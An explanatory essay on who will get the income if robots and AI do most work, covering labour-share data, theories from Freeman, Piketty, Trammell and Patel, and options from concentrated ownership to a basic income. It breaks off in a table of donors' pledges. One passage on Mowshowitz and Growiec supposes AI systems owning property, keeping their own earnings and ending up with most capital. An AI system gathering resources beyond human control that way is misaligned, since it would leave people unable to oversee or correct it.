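# Who should own the machines: concentrated ownership, cheap personal machines or a universal basic income

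## Who gets the income when machines do the work

Most households today live on wages, or on pensions and benefits that governments fund in large part by taxing wages. If robots and artificial intelligence (AI) come to do most production, money now paid as wages will go to whoever owns the robots and the AI, and everyone else will need another way to get a share of what the economy produces. A few owners could keep the machines and share the proceeds. Every household could own a capable machine. Governments could tax the owners and pay everyone a basic income, or everyone could hold shares in the firms that own the machines.

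### Capital, labour and the split between them

Economists divide the inputs to production into labour, which is human work, and capital, which is every other input. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of a barber's shop, where the chair and the scissors are capital. Machines, buildings, software and data centres are capital too.

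When a customer pays for a haircut, part of the money goes to the barber as pay and the rest goes to whoever owns the shop and its contents. National income is split the same way. The labour share is the fraction that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. According to Trammell, the capital share in rich countries has historically ranged from 20 to 40 percent.

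Workers' share of income in the United States has recently been shrinking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the labour share in businesses outside farming at 53.0 percent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest in a series that begins in 1947. The average for the 1980s was 62.4 percent, according to Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter. This second measure covers the whole economy, not only businesses, and the income left after employees' pay includes some taxes and the earnings of the self-employed as well as income from capital. Worldwide, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, estimated the labour share at 52.3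 percent in 2024, as reported in Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*.

Pay can rise while the labour share falls, because the share falls whenever output per hour grows faster than real pay per hour. In the United States, output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hourly pay rose 1.0 percent after inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Other income therefore grew faster than pay. Forecasters disagree about how much further the share will fall.

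Wages have spread income widely because nearly everyone is born with the ability to work, and nobody can supply more than one person's labor. A surgeon may earn ten times what a cleaner earns, but she cannot accumulate the working hours of ten thousand people and leave them to her children. Ownership of machines has no such limit, so one person can own a million of them while another owns none.

Wealth is more unequally distributed than income. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. For the United States, Trammell gives 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. America is more unequal than other rich countries, but in every time and place on record, a few people have held a larger share of the wealth than of the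 income. The top 1 percent of American households had 31.7 percent of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, nearly as much as the bottom 90 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026). Poorer households hold an even smaller share of company stock, the kind of wealth closest to owning the machines, than of wealth overall. The poorer half of households held 1.1 percent of shares and mutual funds in early 2026, according to Federal Reserve data in FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

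So far, machines have also helped people who own none. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when hammers are plentiful, workers become scarce by comparison and their wages rise. Economists call machines complements to workers if adding machines raises labour's share of income, and substitutes if it raises capital's share. Trammell follows the standard view that machines have been complements up to now, but expects them to become substitutes under full automation, when machines can do every task that production needs.

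### Freeman's question

In *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2015), the Harvard labour economist Richard Freeman asks readers to imagine a machine that could do their job and earn what they earn. A worker who owns the machine keeps the income and can enjoy the free time or look for other work, perhaps at lower pay. If somebody else owns it, the worker loses the job and has to look for a worse one, while the owner collects the earnings. Freeman concludes that the effect of a new technology on people's well-being depends mainly on who owns it, however fast it arrives and whichever skills it replaces. He warns of a modern feudalism in which a few billionaires dominate both markets and governments.

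Three years later Freeman (2018), in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work*, condensed the argument into three "laws of robo-economics", a play on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics:

1. Robots become better substitutes for human workers over time.
2. Technology cuts the cost of these substitutes, which drives down wages in the lines of work where robots compete with people.
3. The effect of the technology on incomes depends on who owns it.

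The first two are predictions about technology. Freeman had price data for the falling cost. Across six rich economies, the price of robots dropped by about half between 1990 and 2005, and to about a fifth of its 1990 level after adjusting for better quality. His evidence for the growing ability to substitute was mainly the widening range of occupations in which machines had begun to do human tasks. He worries about pay rather than jobs running out. By the principle of comparative advantage, firms go on hiring people for whatever people do more cheaply than machines, even if machines are better at everything. But workers who lose out to robots move into the remaining jobs and push down wages there too.

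The law about ownership matters only as far as the other two come true. Trammell points out that two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, and that this adds very little to inequality because carrots bring in a tiny share of national income. Concentrated ownership of robots would add as little to inequality if robots earned as little as carrots.

Freeman's thought experiment also assumes that the machine keeps earning the worker's old wage. By his own second law, the price of that work should fall as such machines multiply, so owning your replacement could be worth much less than the job was. The experiment also leaves out the gain to people who own no machine but pay lower prices as customers. Even with both effects included, it still matters who owns the machines, and Freeman's remedy is to spread the ownership of shares.

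The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a shorter and more political version in an October 2015 Reddit question-and-answer session, reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). Asked whether automation would cause mass unemployment, he answered that if machines make everything we need, the outcome depends on distribution. Everyone can have "a life of luxurious leisure" if the wealth is shared, and most people can end up "miserably poor" if the machine-owners successfully lobby against redistribution. He thought the trend was towards the second outcome, with technology driving ever greater inequality. That last claim goes further than the evidence, since Freeman lists trade, immigration and weaker unions as causes of inequality alongside technology. But Hawking adds a problem to Freeman's question of who owns the machines, which is that the owners may be able to block redistribution.

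### What an owner actually has

Ownership of an asset combines the right to receive what it earns (income rights) with the right to decide how it is used (control rights).

Suppose a cab brings in $300 a day after fuel and repairs, and renting one costs $100 a day. A driver who owns her cab keeps the whole $300 and decides when to work, when to replace the car and whether to sell it. A driver who rents keeps $200. He can choose where to drive, but the cab firm sets the rent and can stop renting to him at any time. Someone who holds 1 percent of the shares in a firm that rents out a hundred cabs receives $100 a day without working, if the firm pays out all the rent it collects. She can vote at the annual meeting, but 1 percent of the votes is too few to decide which cars the firm buys.

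Official statistics divide the owner-driver's income between labour and capital. The ILO's labour share, as defined in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), counts employees' pay plus the part of self-employed income that is a reward for work. By this definition, about $200 of her $300 counts as labour income and $100 as capital income.

If the cabs drove themselves and fares stayed the same, the owner could stay at home and still make $300. The renter would get nothing, since the firm would no longer need him. The shareholder's income would rise from $100 to $300, although she had no real say in the decision. In practice, fares would probably fall as driverless cabs multiplied, and the owner's and shareholder's incomes would fall with them.

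Economists also divide capital income into the normal return and rent. The normal return is what a cab must earn for anyone to bother buying one. Rent here means any income above that, due to scarcity or market power. If the city licenses only a thousand cabs and more people want rides than those cabs can carry, each licensed cab earns rent. A government can in principle tax away the rent without discouraging anyone from buying a cab, but it cannot do so with the normal return.

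Income and control can belong to different people in large firms too. Freeman counts as ownership anything from shares that carry a vote on how a firm is run to a claim on its earnings alone. The political theorist Markus Furendal notes in *Collective ownership of AI* (2024) that managers arguably hold the real control when a company has many small shareholders. In some firms the founders keep a majority of the votes through a special class of shares; at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive. State ownership has the same weakness, because a small political elite can abuse property that nominally belongs to everyone if the country lacks democratic control. Private owners don't have all the income or control either, since the state takes part of the income through taxes and part of the control through safety rules.

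### Four ways to arrange it

Concentrated ownership means that most machines belong to a few people or firms, or to the state as sole owner. These owners both receive the income from the machines and control them. Everyone else depends on whatever wages remain, cheaper goods, and what the owners or the state hand out. Private ownership of AI already looks much like this. Furendal cites a count in which industry released 108 AI models in 2023 and universities released 28. Nationalising the companies would transfer the same powers to a government.

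A personal machine is a robot or AI system that a household owns and directs. The household has both kinds of right, like the driver who owns her cab. It might use the machine to cook and mend the roof, or hire it out for money. A government could give households these machines, or families could buy them once they were cheap enough.

Under a universal basic income (UBI), the government uses taxes to make regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The owners keep their machines and still decide how to use them. Each citizen has a claim on the state, and the legislature can change the size of the payment.

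Universal basic capital falls between personal machines and a basic income. It gives each person an equal grant of assets such as company shares, often with limits on selling them. Large firms still run the machines, but each person owns a piece of them and lives partly on the dividends. A public wealth fund is a variant in which the state owns the portfolio and pays the returns to citizens or spends the money on them. Like the cab firm's shareholder, recipients have a right to income but very little control. With a fund, their only say may be their vote in the next general election. A country could also combine these schemes, for instance by using a fund's returns to pay a basic income.

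### What would count as a solution

The first priority should be that people can pay for food, a home and medical care even if nobody will buy their work. The income this requires depends on prices, and machines may lower many of them.

People disagree much more about the gap between the richest and the rest. Some would accept any gap so long as everybody had enough. Furendal's distinction between the demands of justice and those of democracy is useful here, because very large fortunes may give their owners too much power over government even if everyone lives comfortably. For scale, the highest Gini coefficient for income that Trammell finds for any country in any year is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

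Independence is the ability to say no to an employer, an official or a donor without losing your livelihood. Wage earners have some independence when they can work for somebody else. People who depend on one payer for all their income have less, even if the payer is generous.

Another consideration is stability, meaning whether the arrangement outlasts elections, bad investments and one spendthrift generation. Trammell expects stability to matter more under full automation than it does now, because a family that spends its fortune could almost never earn it back. Stability can conflict with independence, since a rule against selling shares protects people's income but takes away a choice that owners normally have.

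How well each arrangement does on these tests depends on how people behave, and its supporters usually make unstated assumptions about that. Concentrated ownership leaves most people relying on owners to share. Trammell argues that unless the rich become "unprecedentedly philanthropic", a steep worldwide tax on capital or its income is essentially the only way to keep inequality from growing extreme. Personal machines and grants of shares work only if people keep productive assets they could sell for cash, and the designers of such schemes usually limit selling, which suggests they doubt that people will. Living on a basic income or on dividends raises the old worry about idleness, and defenders of either have to believe that most people would use free income well.

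The last belief is that the powerful will keep paying once they no longer need anyone's work. A basic income depends on this most plainly, since machine owners could lobby to cut it, as Hawking feared. Property depends on the powerful too, because a personal robot or a share is worth something only while courts and police enforce the owner's title to it.

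## Whether income will move from wages to machine owners

All the arrangements for sharing the machines respond to the forecast that most income will come from machines and little from human work. If the forecast is wrong, wages will keep distributing income much as they do now, and few people will need a dividend or a basic income to live on. The outcome depends mostly on how easily machines can replace workers, and economists disagree about how far that replacement will go.

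### More machines, more income for their owners?

Suppose an economy has a fixed number of workers and 100 machines. Each machine earns its owner $10 a day and the workers earn $2,000 between them, so a third of all income goes to owners. Then the owners build another 100 machines. Either of these results could follow:

| | Income per machine | Owners' income | Workers' income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
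| 100 machines | $10 | $1,000 | $2,000 | 33% |
| 200 machines, complements | $4 | $800 | $2,800 | 22% |
| 200 machines, substitutes | $8 | $1,600 | $2,300 | 41% |

Doubling the number of machines raises wages whether machines complement workers or substitute for them. When they are complements, there are too few workers to use all the machines, and the earnings of each machine fall so far that the owners' total income drops. When they are substitutes, the new machines need hardly any workers and keep most of their earning power.

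Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly firms switch to machines when workers become relatively more expensive. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) describes firms with an elasticity of 2, which use 20 percent more equipment per worker when wages rise 10 percent relative to equipment costs. Adding more machines raises the capital share if the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1. In the table, the elasticity is about 0.55 for the complements and 1.9 for the substitutes.

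Trammell and Patel compare the complements case to a desert where a few people own all the wells. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if they all dig until water is abundant, its price collapses, their combined income falls, and the benefit goes to everyone who drinks.

### Why Piketty was probably wrong about the past

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or an heir who squanders the fortune interrupts it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. This makes incomes more unequal only if capital keeps earning good returns as it accumulates, so his argument requires an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1. He held that it had been above 1 for centuries.

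Trammell and Patel side with his critics. They cite a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least in the United States. Among countries with equally advanced technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as expected if the elasticity is below 1. Inventors also concentrate on saving labour, whereas if robots could already stand in for workers, a firm with a hundred workers and a thousand equivalent robots would gain ten times as much from making the robots 1 percent better as from making the workers 1 percent better. And if capital could already expand production without more workers, each improvement in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, yet the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace.

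Piketty's evidence that capital's share of income rises and falls with the amount of capital comes from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century, when capital was scarce relative to output and its share dipped. But both governments regulated capital unusually heavily then. Matthew Rognlie found in 2014 that the amount of capital and its share of income moved in opposite directions after he left out housing and corrected for depreciation and prices.

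This is good evidence about the past. But the more a shortage of workers has held down owners' income, the more that income will rise if machines end the shortage.

### The fall in the labour share since 2000

American workers' share of income has nevertheless fallen a long way. In businesses outside farming, it fell from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026) to 63.9 percent at the start of 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) and 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, a figure the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised down from 53.0. Over the year to that quarter, output per hour rose 2.4 percent and real hourly pay 0.7 percent, a wider gap than first estimated. Across the whole economy, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of national income (Main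 Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

AI did not start the decline in labor's share of US income. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dated the start of the decline to 2001. Since 2010 the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent, so seven to ten of the eleven points it has fallen since 2000 were lost before chatbots became common. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that the surprising gains in American productivity so far also predate AI.

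If machines and workers have been complements, adding machines would have raised the labour share, so that alone cannot explain the decline either. Other possible causes are weaker bargaining power, wider profit margins and technology that takes over particular tasks. Phillips says workers' bargaining position has worsened markedly in the past five years. Profit margins have also grown. American non-financial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

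There is less evidence on AI's own effect. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Minniti and colleagues which found that AI development lowers the labour share across European regions. It also describes AI's economic impact so far as disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. The labour share has kept falling as AI has spread, from 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.7 percent in the third, but nobody yet knows how much of that fall is due to AI.

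### Three cases for the future

Growiec and colleagues set out what could happen next with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. In their model, every machine needs instructions from a person or from AI software. Physical capital, K, includes robots and the computers in data centres. It combines with a supply of instructions, S, to produce output, Y:

Y = [αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ]^(1/θ)

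The instructions come from human mental work, H, and from AI:

S = [βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω]^(1/ω)

The weights α and β set how much each input matters. The exponents θ and ω determine how easily one input can replace the other. A negative exponent makes them complements, and a positive one makes them substitutes. Growiec and colleagues keep θ negative throughout, since machines and instructions are useless without each other. The three cases differ in ω, which determines whether AI can replace human thinking.

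| Case | Can AI replace human thinking? | Human work's share in the long run | Physical capital's share | AI software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | No (ω below 0) | The rest | Constant, below 100% | 0 |
| Partial automation | In some essential tasks | The rest | Constant, below 100% | 0 |
| Full automation | Yes (ω above 0) | 0 | 100% | 0 |

When AI is only a tool, people remain the scarce input. AI raises output, and its owners' income may rise for a while. But as software becomes plentiful, its share of income falls to zero and inequality returns towards its earlier level.

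Partial automation leads to the same result, but it takes longer and workers can earn more in the meantime. Workers move into the tasks that AI cannot do. Those tasks limit the rest of production, so customers spend a growing share of their money on them, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues from such bottlenecks and falling prices that automation could be good for workers, but only if the machines vastly outperform them. People who do the essential tasks that resist automation would probably see large pay rises, while people whose whole job AI can do would earn no more than it costs to have a machine do it.

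In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, hardware is the scarce input under full automation. Owners of a good program can copy it onto every suitable machine, so one more copy adds almost nothing to output, while one more robot or chip adds a great deal. All income therefore ends up with the owners of physical capital, though software's share may rise sharply first, until there is too little hardware to run it on. This matters for the choice between the remedies, because in the long run value could shift from shares in AI laboratories to shares in the companies that own data centres and robots. The framework leaves out market power, however, and a firm with the only first-rate model could charge well above the cost of copying it for a long time.

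The framework gives no dates and no figure for the level at which physical capital's share of income becomes constant. Under partial automation, that share could be 35 percent or 75 percent, a difference that would matter to households living on wages.

For now the world looks closest to the first case. A 2025 study by Jabłońska found that human mental work and digital software have been complements over recent decades. For the last case, Trammell and Patel cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined answers gave a 25 percent chance that machines will be able to do all human work by 2058, with a median date just after 2100. Many of them would probably give earlier dates now.

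Full automation in the economic sense requires only that every kind of work have a machine-made alternative that customers find nearly as good. People may always prefer to watch human athletes, for example, as long as they do not shift most of their spending to the human version as the machine version becomes cheap.

### Why the gap might never stop growing

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be about as unequal as the ownership of the assets that produce them. In that case, if everyone held assets in the same proportions, the American Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the current coefficient for wealth.

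Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise because poorer people own assets that are less likely to gain from automation. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making or running robots. The price of the median American home would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might at least hold solar panels one day. Company shares are better placed to gain, but the richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of them, the next 9 percent own 39 percent, and everybody else owns 7 percent. Trammell and Patel calculate a Gini coefficient well over 0.9 for shares and think ownership of private start-ups is even more concentrated.

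If everybody then paid the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, income inequality would stay very high, with a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95. But some people save more than others, and rich investors tend to earn more on their savings. One reason is that larger funds can hire better managers, which Piketty illustrated with the returns on American university endowments between 1980 and 2010. Another is that many of the fastest-growing firms are private and closed to small investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

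Small differences in growth rates can widen gaps in wealth. If one family has ten times as much wealth as another, and its fortune grows at 6 percent a year after spending while the other's grows at 4 percent, it will have 26 times as much after fifty years and 67 times as much after a hundred.

Today several things limit how much income becomes concentrated among existing owners of capital. As capital accumulates, its return falls and wages rise. Young people can save part of their pay, and founders of new firms overtake old fortunes. Under full automation there would be hardly any wages to save from, and machines that existing owners could buy and leave to their heirs would do the work of entrepreneurs. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones by combining underused workers with imported equipment. They would lose this way of catching up, and each country's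 income relative to the others would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Sharing income within the United States would therefore not help people in Kenya.

The gap in returns between large and small investors is the less certain half of this argument, because AI could give small investors excellent advice or make it cheap to pool their savings and buy into private firms. Trammell and Patel acknowledge this but doubt that the gap will close completely. Even if returns are equal, the people who persistently save the most still grow richer relative to everyone else when there is no redistribution.

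### Two replies that attack different premises

Albrecht accepts that AI may make it easier to substitute capital for labour and that capital's share of income may rise a long way. But he denies that this would take the share to 100 percent. That would happen if people had no advantage in any task, or if capital kept growing faster than labour without limit. He thinks the second case requires an implausible assumption about returns.

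Owners keep adding machines only while a new one earns enough to cover its own loss of value and compensate savers for waiting. Albrecht puts the reward for waiting at 3 to 5 percent a year. Advanced AI chips may lose 30 percent of their value in a year, mostly because better ones come out. At that rate, a new machine must earn at least 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist, for owners to keep adding more. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share of income might level off at 50, 70 or 80 percent.

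This is a fair objection to treating 100 percent as the default, but it may be weaker than it looks, because the progress that makes old chips obsolete also lets next year's savings buy better ones. Albrecht acknowledges that progress works in both directions and does not claim to know which effect is stronger. Even a capital share of 80 percent would offer little reassurance about inequality, since the share in American business is now about 47 percent. Total wages could still rise, because a labour share of 20 percent would be worth more than today's 53 percent if total income tripled.

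In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, and calls it basic math. But he disputes their unstated assumptions that people will remain the main owners of capital, that they will keep control of their decisions when AI systems can outthink them, and that courts will honour property claims of any size forever. He argues that if AI systems are allowed to own property, the best investors will be AIs, which will end up with the capital, and that if they aren't, they will find it hard to do business at all.

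Growiec and colleagues describe a version of this outcome. If AI systems came to keep their own earnings, people could go on working and trading in a human economy that became a negligible part of the whole. Inequality among people might even decline, because almost all the growth would go to the machines. No scheme for sharing income among people would work in that case, so Mowshowitz's objection doesn't favour one scheme over another.

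Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would be the main problem even if people stayed in charge. He would happily live in great comfort while other people owned galaxies, provided the political order was stable, though he takes seriously the worry that wealth turns into power. He thinks Albrecht misses the point by analyzing how easily machines can replace workers in a world where they already have. But Albrecht is mostly concerned with an earlier period, the decades in which firms still need workers, and he argues that a tax on capital would lower wages during that time.

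### Workers before full automation

Workers could lose out well before machines can do everything. Many own some capital, such as retirement savings, so automation can cut their pay while raising their income from that capital. But if they get a lower return than rich investors do, the gain may not make up for the loss. Fast automation would also leave them less time to save before their pay falls. Even so, slowing automation might be the wrong response if a government could instead tax the gains and share them out.

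AI is improving quickly. Growiec and colleagues cite measurements showing that the computing power devoted to leading AI models doubles every six months, and the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete doubles every seven months. Firms hand work over to AI more slowly, and Growiec and colleagues think this lag is one likely reason the economic effects have been modest so far.

Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models when automation would leave households worse off. The households differ in skill and wealth, and they save in case they lose their skilled work. Automation raises productivity and helps skilled workers, but it also takes paid tasks from unskilled workers and makes old equipment obsolete. Under one set of assumptions, automation hits unskilled workers hard, makes it harder for them to become skilled, wears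 out old capital quickly and enriches only a few owners. In the long run, households as a whole then consume less than they would without automation. Under the other set, which has larger productivity gains, less damage to unskilled work and old equipment, and broader ownership, they consume more.

Using American data on AI adoption, investment, pay, share ownership and spending habits, Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two. He chose the harsher assumptions as a stress test, including one with little evidence behind it, that automation makes it harder for unskilled workers to move up. When he instead assumes that AI helps people acquire skills, consumption rises substantially at the same level of automation. Ownership matters in the model because automation creates income above the normal return on capital, and a household with no stake in that income has only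 its wages to make up for the tasks it loses.

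## The case for concentrated ownership

If governments do nothing, the machines will belong to whoever builds or buys them, and a few owners will probably hold most of them. Some people think this is the best arrangement available. They argue that large owners get more out of their capital, that competition forces them to pass on most of the gain, and that people without machines can live very well if the economy grows fast enough.

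### Why large owners earn more

Trammell and Patel want heavy taxes on capital, yet they concede that concentrated ownership can raise output. Investing has fixed costs, since finding out whether a private robotics company is any good takes about the same work whether the investor has a thousand dollars or a billion. If the investigation costs $1 million, that is 0.01 percent of a $10 billion fund but a hundred times the savings of someone with $10,000, so she buys something safer and better known that pays less. The problem grows as more of a firm's value lies in its technology, because outsiders cannot judge secret technology and publishing it would destroy some of its value.

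Trammell goes further in a note for economists, arguing that if people could borrow freely against future income and deals cost nothing to arrange, small savers would hand their capital to a few investors in return for a proportional share of the proceeds. On this view, widespread ownership survives only because markets work badly, and any tax that slows concentration reduces output.

Under full automation, taxing owners could slow growth a lot, because machines build more machines and the growth rate depends on how much owners reinvest. Suppose machines earn 20 percent a year and owners reinvest 60 percent of that. Output grows 12 percent a year and is thirty times as large after thirty years. If a tax cuts reinvestment to 40 percent, output grows 8 percent a year and is ten times as large after thirty years. By then, a tenth of the income in the first economy is worth as much as three tenths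 in the second, but anyone living on that tenth has less in all the years before.

The scale argument is about who picks the investments and has little bearing on who should receive the income, so it justifies large funds and large firms better than large fortunes. If a hundred thousand people pool $10,000 each, they have a billion dollars to invest, and the investigation costs each of them $10. Trammell and Patel suggest making it easier for small investors to pool their money, for instance by letting banks invest deposits more freely. They also mention the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2025 proposal to merge the leading AI projects into a few huge companies, which governments would regulate like utilities and whose shares anyone could buy.

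Some of the extra return is also a transfer. An investor who invests in a good start-up before the public can buy shares takes a gain that other savers would otherwise have had. Total output rises only if she directs the money to a better firm than it would have gone to without her.

### Cheaper goods

People who invent or introduce a new technology usually keep very little of its value. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated their share using data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He treated an innovation as something that lowers the cost of production. The innovator can charge more than the new cost until rivals catch up and the price falls. Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 7 percent of the gain as extra profit at first, and he judged that this share shrank by about 20 percent a year. Over the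 whole life of an innovation, they kept about 2.2 percent of its value, and most of the rest went to buyers.

Trammell and Patel cite Nordhaus and give the example of railways, where most of the growth went to people who bought and sold goods that had become cheap to move, and much less to the engineers and owners.

Nordhaus's 2.2 percent estimate is strong evidence that competition used to spread the gains from technology, but it measures only rent. The owners of the trains and factories also earned the normal return on everything they had invested. Under full automation, nearly all income could be normal return, so owners could receive almost all of it even if competition eliminated rent. The estimate also comes from a period when rivals could copy most innovations, which they may not be able to do if AI favours very large firms.

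More important, the buyers in Nordhaus's data had wages. If prices fall by 90 percent, someone with $5,000 a year can buy what used to cost $50,000, but someone with no income still can't buy anything. Mowshowitz makes this objection to people who trust markets to look after everyone. Prices fall and quality rises, he writes, and then "anyone without enough capital starves anyway." Cheap goods do make it much less expensive to support people, because even a small pension or gift would buy a lot.

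### Paying for the machines

Someone has to pay for data centres and robot factories before they produce anything, and investors do it because they expect to own the result. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, raised $75 billion when it sold shares to the public in 2026, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX's Gwynne Shotwell pledges $320M in stock to Trump Accounts*. Investors may build less if they expect a government to take most of the returns.

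A distant tax matters less for assets that don't last long. If advanced chips lose 30 percent of their value a year, as Albrecht supposes, a chip bought in 2027 will have lost about 94 percent of its value by 2035, so a tax that starts in 2040 should hardly affect the decision to buy it. The tax would do more to discourage founding companies, whose value lies in profits decades away.

Nordhaus's estimate may weaken this part of the case, because innovators who went ahead for 2 percent of the value they created might also have gone ahead for 1.5 percent. Defenders can answer that most new ventures fail, so the rewards have to be large to justify the risk, and that thin margins make even a small tax more likely to stop a project. Nordhaus's figure is an average and does not show which effect is larger.

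The incentive argument is strongest while people still do the inventing. Trammell and Patel point out that under full automation nobody would need to reward hard work or entrepreneurship, so saving would be the only thing left to encourage. Mowshowitz doubts that a tax would be harmless even then. The robots might work as much as before, but whoever directs them would give them different tasks if the tax changed which tasks paid best.

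### Does the gap matter if everyone has enough?

Technology analyst Ben Thompson replied to Trammell and Patel in *AI and the Human Condition* (Stratechery, January 2026). He argues that if AI can do every job, it can do every job for everyone, and asks whether it matters that you don't own the robots if you already have every material thing you want. He also finds it odd to imagine such powerful machines existing under the property law of 2025, and considers this the wrong time to discourage investment.

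Thompson's answer assumes that people mind poverty more than inequality, but he also gives reasons to doubt this. He recalls that his first flight, at about age ten, made him feel privileged because many of his friends in small-town Wisconsin had never flown. Now anyone can open Instagram and see strangers on private jets. He concludes that happiness depends on how people compare with others, and that technology has made many feel worse off by widening the range of people they compare themselves with.

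But he thinks Trammell and Patel apply this insight selectively. If people still envy each other in a world of plenty, they will also still want human company, human art and human partners, and will pay for them. He cites farming as a precedent. In 1810, 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture. Two centuries later 1 percent did, and people had moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined.

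Workers could still earn a substantial income. If total income tripled and people spent a tenth of it on human work, workers would receive about 60 percent of what they earn today, and goods would be much cheaper. A popular singer would earn far more than someone with no particular talent, and much of the money would come from the owners as customers.

Trammell and Patel exclude this case by definition, because they count automation as full only if customers do not shift most of their spending to the human version. The disagreement is therefore about future tastes, and there is little evidence about them. Thompson notes that Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated video, had fallen to 59th in Apple's App Store, behind more than ten social apps built around people. That is one app in one month, and early AI video may be weak evidence of what people will prefer when the machines are much better.

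Mowshowitz is less troubled by comparisons. He cites a review of earlier research, published in *Nature*, which found that economic inequality is not associated with worse well-being or mental health. This supports the view that governments should worry about poverty first. However, the research covers only existing levels of inequality, and no country on record has come near the Gini coefficient of about 0.95 that Trammell and Patel have in mind. The research also cannot rule out Mowshowitz's greater worry, that great wealth turns into political power.

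### One owner for everything

The scale argument implies that if bigger owners always earn more, the most productive arrangement is for one owner to hold all the capital. If that owner is the state, it can pay everyone the same. Trammell and Patel think the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy is to spread power. They write that people who care only about output and equal incomes might as well choose communism.

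The best-known slogan for public abundance is the title of the British writer Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). Bastani expects automation, solar power and other technologies to make most things extremely cheap. He argues that private firms cannot make money from something that costs almost nothing to copy, so they use patents and monopolies to keep it scarce. His programme is less centralised than the slogan suggests, combining free public services, including housing, transport, education and health care, with worker co-operatives and local public ownership.

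State ownership of industry has a poor record, partly because planners could not know what millions of customers wanted or what each factory could do. Trammell replies that a state could own every machine without planning production. AI entrepreneurs could compete inside the public sector, try out new products and respond to local prices. Citizens would vote and receive cash to spend as they chose, but they would not make decisions about production.

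This solves the problem of knowledge better than the problem of discipline. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that managers of socialist firms had little reason to avoid losses because they expected the state to cover them, a condition he called the soft budget constraint. A state that owned all the competitors would also be tempted to rescue the ones that failed. Firms run by AI might be easier to close than firms run by people, since a government would lose no votes by closing a firm with no employees.

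State ownership would also require voters or officials to choose between bigger payments now and faster growth, whereas wealthy private owners save a lot for their own reasons. In the example above, cutting reinvestment from 60 to 40 percent left the economy two thirds smaller after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. Citizens would also depend on state payments for nearly everything, and whoever controlled the state would control those payments.

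### What owners have given so far

If a few private owners hold the machines, everyone else will depend on gifts unless they can sell their work or the state taxes the owners. Mowshowitz thinks private charity could be enough, because the cost of supporting everyone would be small compared with total wealth. Pay and benefits are now about half of American national income. If wages disappeared while national income tripled, owners would have to give away about 17 percent of that income every year to replace all of today's pay and benefits, or about 5 percent if it grew tenfold.

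Several large owners have publicly pledged money since December 2025, with most of the gifts going to Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children under 18 that the US government launched in July 2026. These pledges are small compared with what workers earn. American employers pay roughly $16 trillion a year in wages and benefits, or $44 billion a day.

| Commitment | Approximate value | US pay it would cover |
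|---|---|---|
| Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president | $0.32 billion | 10 minutes |
| Michael and Susan Dell | $6.25 billion | 3 hours |
| SpaceX and Elon Musk | $18 billion | 10 hours |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $48 billion | 26 hours |
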